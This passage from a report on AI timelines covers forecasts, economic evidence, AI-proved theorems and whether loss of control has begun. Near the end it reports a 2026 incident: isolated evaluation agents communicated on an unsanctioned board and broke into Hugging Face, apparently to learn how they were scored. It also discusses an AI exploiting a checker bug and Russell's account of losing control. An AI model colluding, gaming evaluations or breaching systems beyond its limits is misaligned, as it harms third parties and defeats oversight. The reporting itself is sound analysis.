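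The expert panel was less far off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2027, and 60% by 2040. The more optimistic panellists often cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one within a year or a year and a half. Less optimistic panellists mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. The apparent solution came from a competitor about 20 months after his statement. Some low forecasts reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award, more than doubts about AI's ability.

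An event that forecasters give a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't discredit the panel. The misses in the table all underestimated progress, but they probably share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That one mistake would have led a forecaster to underestimate progress on nearly every benchmark.

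The panel may be repeating the mistake of underestimating AI progress. In spring 2026, its median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. While the survey was still open, METR measured a horizon of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Even if the horizon doubles only every seven months, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.

Cotra's January prediction of 24 hours by the end of 2026, which she gave up by March, also underestimated progress, but only slightly. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is about 1.7 times as long, a gap of less than three months at the current rate of progress.

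Forecasters predicted AI's economic impact more accurately. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

### Forecasts that were too early

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and that AI would write 90% of code. Because the ledger covers only the most prominent predictions, its 20% success rate doesn't describe forecasters in general.

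Dario Amodei made the prediction about code, and expected it to come true between June and September 2025. By August 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the company's code, so he may have been about a year early for Anthropic. However, Redwood Research notes that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of productivity. In late 2025 AI probably wrote most of Anthropic's code, yet staff reported that it made them only 20–40% faster.

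*AI 2027* did much better. When its writers graded it in August 2026, they found that events had moved at roughly 70–90% of the predicted speed, depending on what they counted and how they averaged. At 75%, the sixteen months since publication would have covered twelve months of the scenario. Its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", described the period well. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

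The writers considered their forecast of public attention their biggest error, because the survey they used to measure it showed no growing concern with AI. They had also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects and concentrate its chips, but they saw no sign of this. The leading American companies had not become secure against insiders and organized criminals either.

The forecasters graded their own predictions and dropped some older items from the comparison. The measure furthest behind schedule was how much AI speeds up AI research. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The situation may have changed quickly, but estimates of this effect may also be too uncertain for grading a forecast.

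### Anthropic's deadline

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had described this as a system with Nobel-level ability that could work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Under a test Redwood Research based on this description, the prediction will clearly have failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI is obviously unable to do practically all AI research without people, along with most other remote scientific and office work.

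Redwood also worked out how fast AI would have to improve to meet Anthropic's date. AI would usually have to succeed at a day's engineering work within the company by March 2026, two weeks' work by June and many months' work by September. By December it would have to do nearly all research engineering. Redwood assumed that time horizons on such work are half as long as those METR measures, so GPT-6 Astra's METR horizon of a working week would correspond to two or three days. That falls between the levels for March and June, so progress is roughly half a year behind what Anthropic's date required.

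Anthropic's prediction will probably not come true on time, but progress has also been faster than Redwood's trend projected. That trend put time horizons at 16 hours for 50% success and three hours for 80% by the end of 2026, and Mythos Preview reached both in April. In January 2026, Amodei predicted AI at the level of Nobel laureates within one to two years, or by early 2028 at the latest.

### Whom to trust

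Sarma and colleagues find something useful in every forecasting method, but no method with a record on AGI.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Respondents know the technology | Answers depend heavily on wording |
| Forecasting platforms | React quickly and do well on short questions | Need narrow criteria and work poorly for distant events |
| Models based on computing power | State their assumptions openly | Modest changes to inputs can move dates by decades |
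| Extending trends | Uses measurements | Cannot foresee breakthroughs or plateaus |

They rate the growth of computing power, investment and the general shift to earlier dates as highly robust signals, and any specific date as a weak signal. The ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurate it is.

The rating for the general shift looks too high, because forecasters read the same news and one another's forecasts, and several timelines models reuse settings from earlier ones. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead everyone to make the same error. They cite an older review of 95 predictions about AI, which found that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The latest results fit this pattern suspiciously well, since the 2023 forecast of 2047 and the 2026 forecast of 2050 are both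 24 years ahead. But the forecast in the 2022 survey was 38 years ahead, and the definitions differ.

Low response rates add to the uncertainty, because a survey can mislead if those who reply differ from those who don't. The mix of respondents affects the results, since those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did.

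It is also unclear whether to rely more on AI experts or skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall.

Company leaders have the clearest motive to exaggerate, because early dates attract investors and staff, but over the eighteen months Todd examined, their forecasts were more accurate than those of most people with less to gain. He suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it usually took six to eighteen months. Applying the same ratios to Anthropic's March 2025 forecast gives a date between late 2026 and early 2031, though a pattern found in short-term forecasts may not hold for longer-term ones.

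## What are the strongest reasons to expect slower change?

Most of the case for slower change concerns what happens after someone invents a capable AI. Organisations take years to reorganise around a new tool, much work has no clear measure of success to train models on, models don't learn a job by doing it, and the money for chips could run out. The economy of late 2026 largely fits these arguments. A quarter of American workplaces use AI, and few firms report any effect on jobs or productivity. But these are stronger reasons to expect a delay in economic transformation than in the arrival of a dangerous system, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research immediately.

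### Invention, application and adoption

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of AI and that its largest effects will take decades. They distinguish inventing a method, such as the large language model, from turning it into products, and both from getting people to use those products and change how they work. Different things limit the speed of each step, so faster invention does little to speed up the others. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

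One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose records software covers about half of American patients, sold it to hospitals as an early warning system. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI transparency an epic deception* reports that Epic claimed an accuracy of 76% to 83%, while the first full independent study found 63%, not much better than a coin toss. The tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and caught only 7% of those that clinicians had missed. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that the tool may have been relying on doctors' own suspicions, because it did no better than chance when given only the data from before they had ordered tests or treatment.

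The sepsis tool is useful mainly as evidence of how long hospitals can use a product before anyone finds out whether it works. It is older than ChatGPT, so we can learn little from it about what current models can do.

Firms may hold back from using AI agents because the agents are unreliable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) pointed out that an agent with "70% accuracy" might always succeed on 70% of tasks, or might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. A firm can give the first agent the tasks it does well, but has to check everything the second one does. His team measured reliability by testing whether agents perform consistently, cope with small changes, notice their own errors and fail without doing serious damage. Over roughly 24 months of new models, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose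 by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more careful about what could prove them wrong. In 2025 they argued that AI's impact would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. In July 2026 Narayanan defended their framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, because a new medicine, for example, would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect organisations to set the pace of social change.

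Their argument is weakest at the discontinuity they allow for. An AI company invents the method, builds the tool and adopts it itself. Its staff are programmers, and it doesn't need approval from an outside institution such as a hospital. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this shortcut already works. Narayanan answers that coding was only about a third of software engineers' work, and that AI isn't shrinking the rest, such as deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If he is right, even instant coding would let an engineer finish at most 1.5 times as many projects. METR's central estimate implies a larger gain at Anthropic, so either that estimate is too high or AI is helping with more than the coding.

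The diffusion argument would be seriously weakened if, for example, hospitals went from a first AI product to routine use without human checks within two or three years. Nothing like that happened in 2026. A single model release can't show whether the argument is right, and its proponents wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had brought them new readers.

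Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that are easier to test. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people already perform close to the limit. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes both predictions but largely accepts their view of the labour market up to 2035. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts against the persuasion prediction but doesn't quite refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity voluntarily.

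### Work that nobody can score

Reinforcement learning works much better for proofs and programs than for business strategies or choices of research topic, because nobody can score the latter quickly. Sceptics therefore expect AI's judgement to lag behind its mathematics and coding. The most famous result of 2026, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, fits this pattern. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines in a language that lets a computer verify each step.

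In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap matters for AI research itself. They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, so that the agents couldn't find the answers online, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the judges firmly rejected both papers the agents wrote.

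*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes what went wrong in two runs, based on over a hundred hours of reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the judges, then dropped them because of results from poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, they mostly added caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

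Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew they were reading AI-written work. The team is known for its scepticism, although it recruited collaborators who disagreed. A second model, running in different supporting software, failed in the same ways, but the test took place before the autumn's models came out.

The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the Riemann proof. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argues that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. A lot of AI research can be scored, for example by the cost of an answer or a benchmark result. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI can speed up this part, but don't expect explosive progress from it. So they disagree with Yudkowsky about how far a company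 can get by improving only what it can measure.

On that question, the evidence from mathematics counts against the sceptics. In July Narayanan thought AI was nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, except possibly in narrow fields. After November that view is hard to maintain for mathematics, where finding a proof takes a great deal of judgement even if checking it takes none. But Levent Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof, so it doesn't show that AI would have chosen the approach on its own.

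The feedback argument would fail if experts regularly accepted agents' papers on open-ended questions. That hasn't happened in 2026, and METR's tests of judgement also found that AI fell short of the human standard. Kapoor's group plans to repeat its test with newer models. If transformative AI is two years away, some of the agents' papers should start to pass in 2027. Experts could keep rejecting them long after AI has proved all the famous theorems if it is twenty years away.

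### Learning on the job

METR compares its tasks to what a new hire could do, and current AI remains like a new hire in one respect, because its training normally ends before it starts the job. Someone who joins an accounts department learns which suppliers send their invoices late and whom to ask about them, and after six months needs little help. A model can read notes and old messages, but its underlying network doesn't change as it works, so it loses anything they don't record.

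The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one. Privacy concerns and regulation also limit how much of this knowledge organisations can pool. Narayanan adds that people who sleep on a problem often return with a better way of thinking about it, which current AI can't do. He found that research on continual learning mostly tries to stop models from forgetting and pays little attention to this kind of improvement.

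Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* includes a related doubt from a reader about time horizons. Being able to build a feature in a few weeks doesn't make a junior developer ready to guide a million-line project over several years, and an AI that masters the first kind of task may not soon master the second.

An AI company can get around this in a way a human employee can't, by training the next version of a model on the work of every copy of the current one. A thousand copies working for a month produce about 83 years of experience. If they are doing the company's own research, the company doesn't need a customer's permission to use the records. The wait for the next version can also be short: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. But this approach assumes that training on such records teaches a model what months in a job teach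 a person, which nobody has shown.

AI may also not need to learn on the job to be dangerous. In an interview (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano argues that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling some AI systems, even if those systems were trained entirely inside a data centre. He gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

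Researchers could test the sceptics' claim by keeping one version of a model in the same job for six months and checking whether it needs less correction over time, as a person would. Nobody seems to have published such a trial in 2026, and Narayanan calls his explanations hypotheses. If transformative AI were two years away, either a model should soon pass this trial or frequent retraining should make learning on the job unnecessary. If it were twenty years away, firms would still be explaining the same things to each new model.

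### Data, chips, energy and money

Data seriously limits progress where the only way to get it is to try things in the world. It is less of a limit in mathematics and programming, where models can practise on new problems. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because safety limited how fast companies could expand each round of testing. Learning more about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies will probably not let AI developers run as many of these as they want.

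Chips are already scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that prices had surged for memory chips and other goods that data centres need. Todd reported in the spring that the cost of renting AI chips, which had typically fallen by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. Energy has also become a problem. Kapoor and Narayanan note that few people saw its importance before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and they expect there may be other bottlenecks nobody has noticed yet.

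Investors may stop funding AI's growth before a shortage of electricity limits it. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies' AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about a tenth of that in July. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, which Reuters attributed to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. In December, 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip shares had lost a quarter of its value in two months.

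A funding freeze might delay AI by slowing the growth of effective compute, which Kwa estimated was growing 13-fold a year. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, which leaves a factor of about 4.3 for growth in training compute. If budgets stopped growing but chip prices went back to falling by 30% a year, training compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. By this rough calculation, if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow about 4.3-fold a year instead of 13-fold.

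| Yearly growth from computing power | Yearly growth from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Time for two years' progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold | 3-fold | 13-fold | 2 years |
| 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.5 years |
| 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 6.7 years |

The last row accounts for researchers finding fewer improvements when they have fewer chips for experiments. For two years of progress to take twenty, growth in effective compute would have to slow to 1.3-fold a year. A crash that made companies cut their budgets could bring growth closer to that rate, especially if they also laid off researchers.

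Limits on money are a better argument for expecting slower progress in the 2030s. If AI spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach $16 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of the world economy. Spending growth will have to slow around then unless AI is already making the world much richer. So if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, it could take much longer, which is one reason many forecasts have a long tail.

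This argument would be wrong if progress kept its pace after growth in computing power slowed. Anthropic's record in 2026 is only a partial test. METR found that Anthropic's models improved faster without faster growth in training compute, but the company's chip supply was still growing.

### What the economy shows

Business use of AI is rising steadily. Lichtenberg reports that 25.0% of US establishments use it, according to the latest Census Bureau figures, with rates above 60% in computing and publishing. The overall rate is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated a rate of 40.7% in October for firms with at least 250 employees, up from around 30% in February. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI use in producing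 goods or services. Since 19 October 2026, an executive order has required the Bureau to ask firms about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, which may distort the next figures.

AI has so far changed little for most firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is tiny by the standard of an industrial revolution. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a Census survey, ending in February, in which 95.7% of firms reported no change in employment because of AI. The rest divided almost evenly between increases and decreases.

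McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before. Carollo and colleagues judged the effect on national productivity to be small, and attributed most of the recent improvement in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. Layoffs blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. Employment figures show the construction work on data centres more clearly than any loss of office jobs.

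By contrast, Todd's figures show that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. By November, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Todd had expected that Anthropic's growth might slow once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI, and that it wouldn't have enough chips to keep up its pace. A chip shortage would limit sales even if demand were still growing, so slower growth doesn't necessarily mean that customers are losing interest.

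Chip rents could help tell these explanations apart. Todd estimates that a chip renting for about $2 an hour can run ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability. If those workers became as useful as office staff who cost $50 an hour, companies would bid the rent up well above $2.

| Signal | If transformative AI is two years away | If it is twenty years away | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company revenue | Keeps its 2025 growth rate and passes $2 trillion a year by mid-2028 | Soon takes more than a year to double | $100 billion a year in July for OpenAI and Anthropic; growth slowing by November |
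| Chip rents | Rise sharply | Fall by about 30% a year | Up 30% in four months in early 2026 |
| Business use | Rises steadily | Rises steadily, then levels off | 25% of US establishments |
| Effects on profit and productivity | Small until shortly before | Small each year, but large over decades | Small |

A sudden jump in productivity across many industries would refute the economic argument, and none has occurred in 2026. But the last two rows of the table look much the same whether transformative AI is near or far off, so they are weak evidence about dates. Suppose small effects on profit are 90% likely if transformative AI is far off and 70% likely if it is two years away. Someone who gave the two-year case a 20% chance should lower that only to about 16% after seeing small effects. They should lower it considerably further if revenue took more than a year to double while chips were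 cheap and plentiful.

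## Has the transition to superhuman AI already begun?

By some tests, the transition has begun. AI is now better than people at solving open mathematical problems, and it probably causes a large share of the AI progress at Anthropic. But it has barely changed the wider economy, and people can still correct AI systems or shut them down. It is less clear whether anyone could stop AI development in practice.

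People who argue over whether the transition has begun often mean different things by it. They may mean that AI outperforms people in some field of research, that it drives its own progress, that it has visibly changed the economy, that nobody can stop its development any more, or that people have lost control of it.

### The mathematics of 2026

In mid-2025, AI matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. If those points lie where Riemann expected, mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below any given number very accurately. For primes below a trillion, the error is at most about 1.1 million in a count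 of 37.6 billion.

Few people expected the proof. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

Alpöge published computer code instead of a paper. He said the proof took up more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). That is far too many for anyone to referee in the usual way, so confidence in the proof rests on Lean, the language it is written in, and on the programs that check it. Such a proof can go wrong if it proves something subtly different from the Riemann hypothesis, relies on a hidden assumption, or exploits a bug in the checker.

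*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers ruled these out within a day. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

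A bug in the checker was a real concern, because AI had found several in 2026. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI try this without being asked. He had just written a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It accepted Alpöge's proof, as did several checkers by other programmers, so the proof is correct.

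On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. Both use every product that can be made by multiplying one entry from each row, with no two entries in the same column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 billion billion such products, but the minus signs make it possible to calculate the determinant in a few thousand steps. The theorem shows that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.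 Lance Fortnow, who studies such problems, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

These results were part of a much larger wave. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade, so AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples.

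### Is that superhuman?

Tao has complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and seldom disclose the cost or how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed a test to avoid these gaps in reporting. They gave five AIs 68 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none.

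OpenAI did somewhat better in October with an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model tried about 4,000 open problems and that OpenAI published results on 372 of them. OpenAI considered 63% of those fully solved, or about 6% of the problems tried. It soon withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. Of the published results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

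A 6% success rate is high for problems that people had failed to solve, some of them for decades. A mathematician who solved 6% of the open problems in a field would be among the best in its history. Djbinder's count also partly addresses Tao's complaint about hidden failures, because the list includes the 68 unsolved problems.

People still contributed a lot. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's model mostly got a single prompt per problem, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. The model also built on published work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could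 not be farther apart". Mathematicians also reuse tricks from published work across fields, but few know enough fields to do it as often.

People may have been close to some of these results themselves. Williams notes that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. If the draft holds up, people were able to prove the hypothesis without AI. Even then, AI would have produced dozens of such results in half a year, which no person or group has ever done.

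The results show less about AI's general ability, because AI is still worse than people at research that is harder to check. In *Proofs and Prompts*, several contributors stressed that mathematicians also have to understand their subject and decide which conjectures are worth proving. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but expected some uses to follow once people understood the ideas.

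Other fields offer weaker evidence. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that people and AI were reporting many more security flaws in software, but databases of flaws that attackers exploit were growing much more slowly. On some large projects, such as the Firefox browser, AI was credited with only a small share of the increase.

Eliezer Yudkowsky nevertheless called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". It had that reputation partly because Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagined an AI that turns the solar system into a computer in order to prove it. The actual proof didn't require a computer on that scale, so it came earlier in AI's development than the story suggested. Williams thinks AI may be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

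### Altman's takeoff

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In June, Fortune (2025) reported that people were hotly debating the claim on social media. In the usual sense of takeoff, Altman's claim was premature, because the best public model METR had measured by then had a time horizon of only about two hours.

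Altman argued that people were already using AI to do AI research faster. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", while conceding that it differed from an AI rewriting its own code unaided. He also expected AI's earnings to speed up the process by paying for more data centres, and robots to eventually build more robots. As evidence, he mentioned scientists who said AI made them two or three times as productive, but this was weak evidence because people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

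The claim looks more plausible now. METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply that AI now causes about 38% of the company's progress (the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI caused 80% of that increase). The same calculation gives 7% to 52% with METR's alternative analyses. The central estimate is a large share, but it covers only one company, and Google DeepMind reported no such speed-up. Altman also predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems capable of "novel insights", and AI systems have since produced them in mathematics.

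### Why present growth can't last

By the economic test, the transition hasn't begun, since most firms report that AI has had no effect on employment or productivity. But Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that steady growth of a few per cent a year is a brief exception in history, so we shouldn't treat it as normal.

According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history. At that rate it takes about 700 years to double. Since around 1800 it has grown by over 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. Karnofsky points out that this can't continue for long on a historical scale, because after another 8,200 years of 2% growth the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. That would require several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow, collapse, or speed up until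 it meets some limit sooner.

Some readers objected that people could keep making life better without using more material. Karnofsky defends the claim in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, and it seems unlikely that quality alone could supply so many doublings. His explanation of past growth is less secure. He argues elsewhere that growth has sped up over thousands of years because more people have more ideas, which increase output and so support more people. But in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit and admits that the question is disputed.

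Even if he is right about both, growth could slow instead of exploding. A report for Open Philanthropy found either outcome plausible. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while income per person has grown at a constant rate, so income growth would slow if the number of researchers grew more slowly. But if AI replaced the missing researchers, growth could explode. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding replies that most economists don't expect one, that innovation has slowed, and that many technologies can't become orders of magnitude more efficient.

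Karnofsky's argument provides almost no evidence about whether the transition has begun. If present growth had to end at a random time in the next 8,200 years, the chance of it ending in the next thirty would be under 0.4%. The argument does undermine a common reason for dismissing the possibility, which is that the economy has always grown at about this rate and so will continue to. Any claim that growth is changing now has to rest on evidence about AI.

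### Russell's two transitions

In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes losing control of AI from an earlier transition point. In Russell's account, people lose control when AI systems can achieve their objectives whether or not people share them. The transition point comes earlier, when the time left before that loss is shorter than the time needed to work out how to control such systems. Russell says most of the people he talks to think we have already passed the transition point.

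Suppose AI will become uncontrollable in 2034 and researchers are on course to learn how to control it by 2032. Waiting alone doesn't change the order of these dates, because each year brings both a year closer. But if faster AI progress moves the first date to 2030, AI will become uncontrollable before researchers can control it, and the transition has already happened, possibly without anyone noticing. Disaster still isn't inevitable, because governments could undo the transition by slowing development by three years, which would move the first date to 2033. If nobody works on control, however, the time needed to learn it stays the same while the time left shrinks, so waiting alone is enough to cause the transition. Russell says company staff tell him they are "not really even working on it" because they have to keep ahead of competitors.

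Nobody can measure how long it will take for dangerous AI to arrive or how much work is needed to control it. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 would agree with Russell's acquaintances, who are probably more worried than most people in the field, only if they believed that control needs more than 24 years of work. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts would agree with them even if they believed that control needs only a few more years.

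Losing control also differs from losing the practical ability to stop. Russell says Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. Investors would probably replace a chief executive who stopped alone. One of the chief executives told him that governments won't step in until a Chernobyl-scale disaster happens. This suggests that individual companies can no longer stop in practice. No government has seriously tried to stop them, so it's unclear whether one could.

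Gardels's title goes further than the quoted passage, in which Russell describes the loss of control as still to come. Gardels relies on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI temporarily lost control of those agents. In a lasting loss of control, people would try to shut a system down and fail, whereas OpenAI still decides which of its models run, and investigators could study the agents' reasoning afterwards.

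### Or just more progress?

All this could also be ordinary technical progress that historians may one day call a transition. People worked in steam-powered factories for decades before "industrial revolution" became the usual name for the change. Computers had already beaten the best people at chess and Go, and neither victory began a new era. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would not expect AI's results in mathematics to begin one either until organisations find uses for them.

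Altman's essay supports this view almost as well as it supports his own. He writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is "one smooth curve". If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in every year. Such a curve has no point that marks the start of a takeoff, so it is hard to say where on it his event horizon lies.

AI progress can cross an important threshold even if it is steady, and Epoch AI's measures suggest that its pace changed in 2024. djbinder points out that mathematics differs from Go, where players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines get. Mathematics is cumulative, so once someone has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it.

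Hindsight is probably the right way to judge economic change, which takes decades to measure and usually leaves time to adjust. But it is a poor way to detect a loss of control of AI, because people might discover it only when they could no longer do anything about it.

| Test | Verdict in December 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at open research in one field | Passed, for solving well-defined mathematical problems | Evidence that people secretly supplied most of the key ideas |
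| AI causes a large share of AI progress | Probably passed at Anthropic, not shown for the industry | Similar findings at other companies, or another cause for Anthropic's speed-up |
| Visible economic change | Not passed | A jump in productivity across many industries |
| Practical ability to stop lost | Passed for single companies, untested for governments | A serious attempt by governments to stop development |
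| Control lost | Not passed, despite a temporary failure in July | An AI system that people try to shut down and can't |

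## How could superhuman AI cause human extinction?

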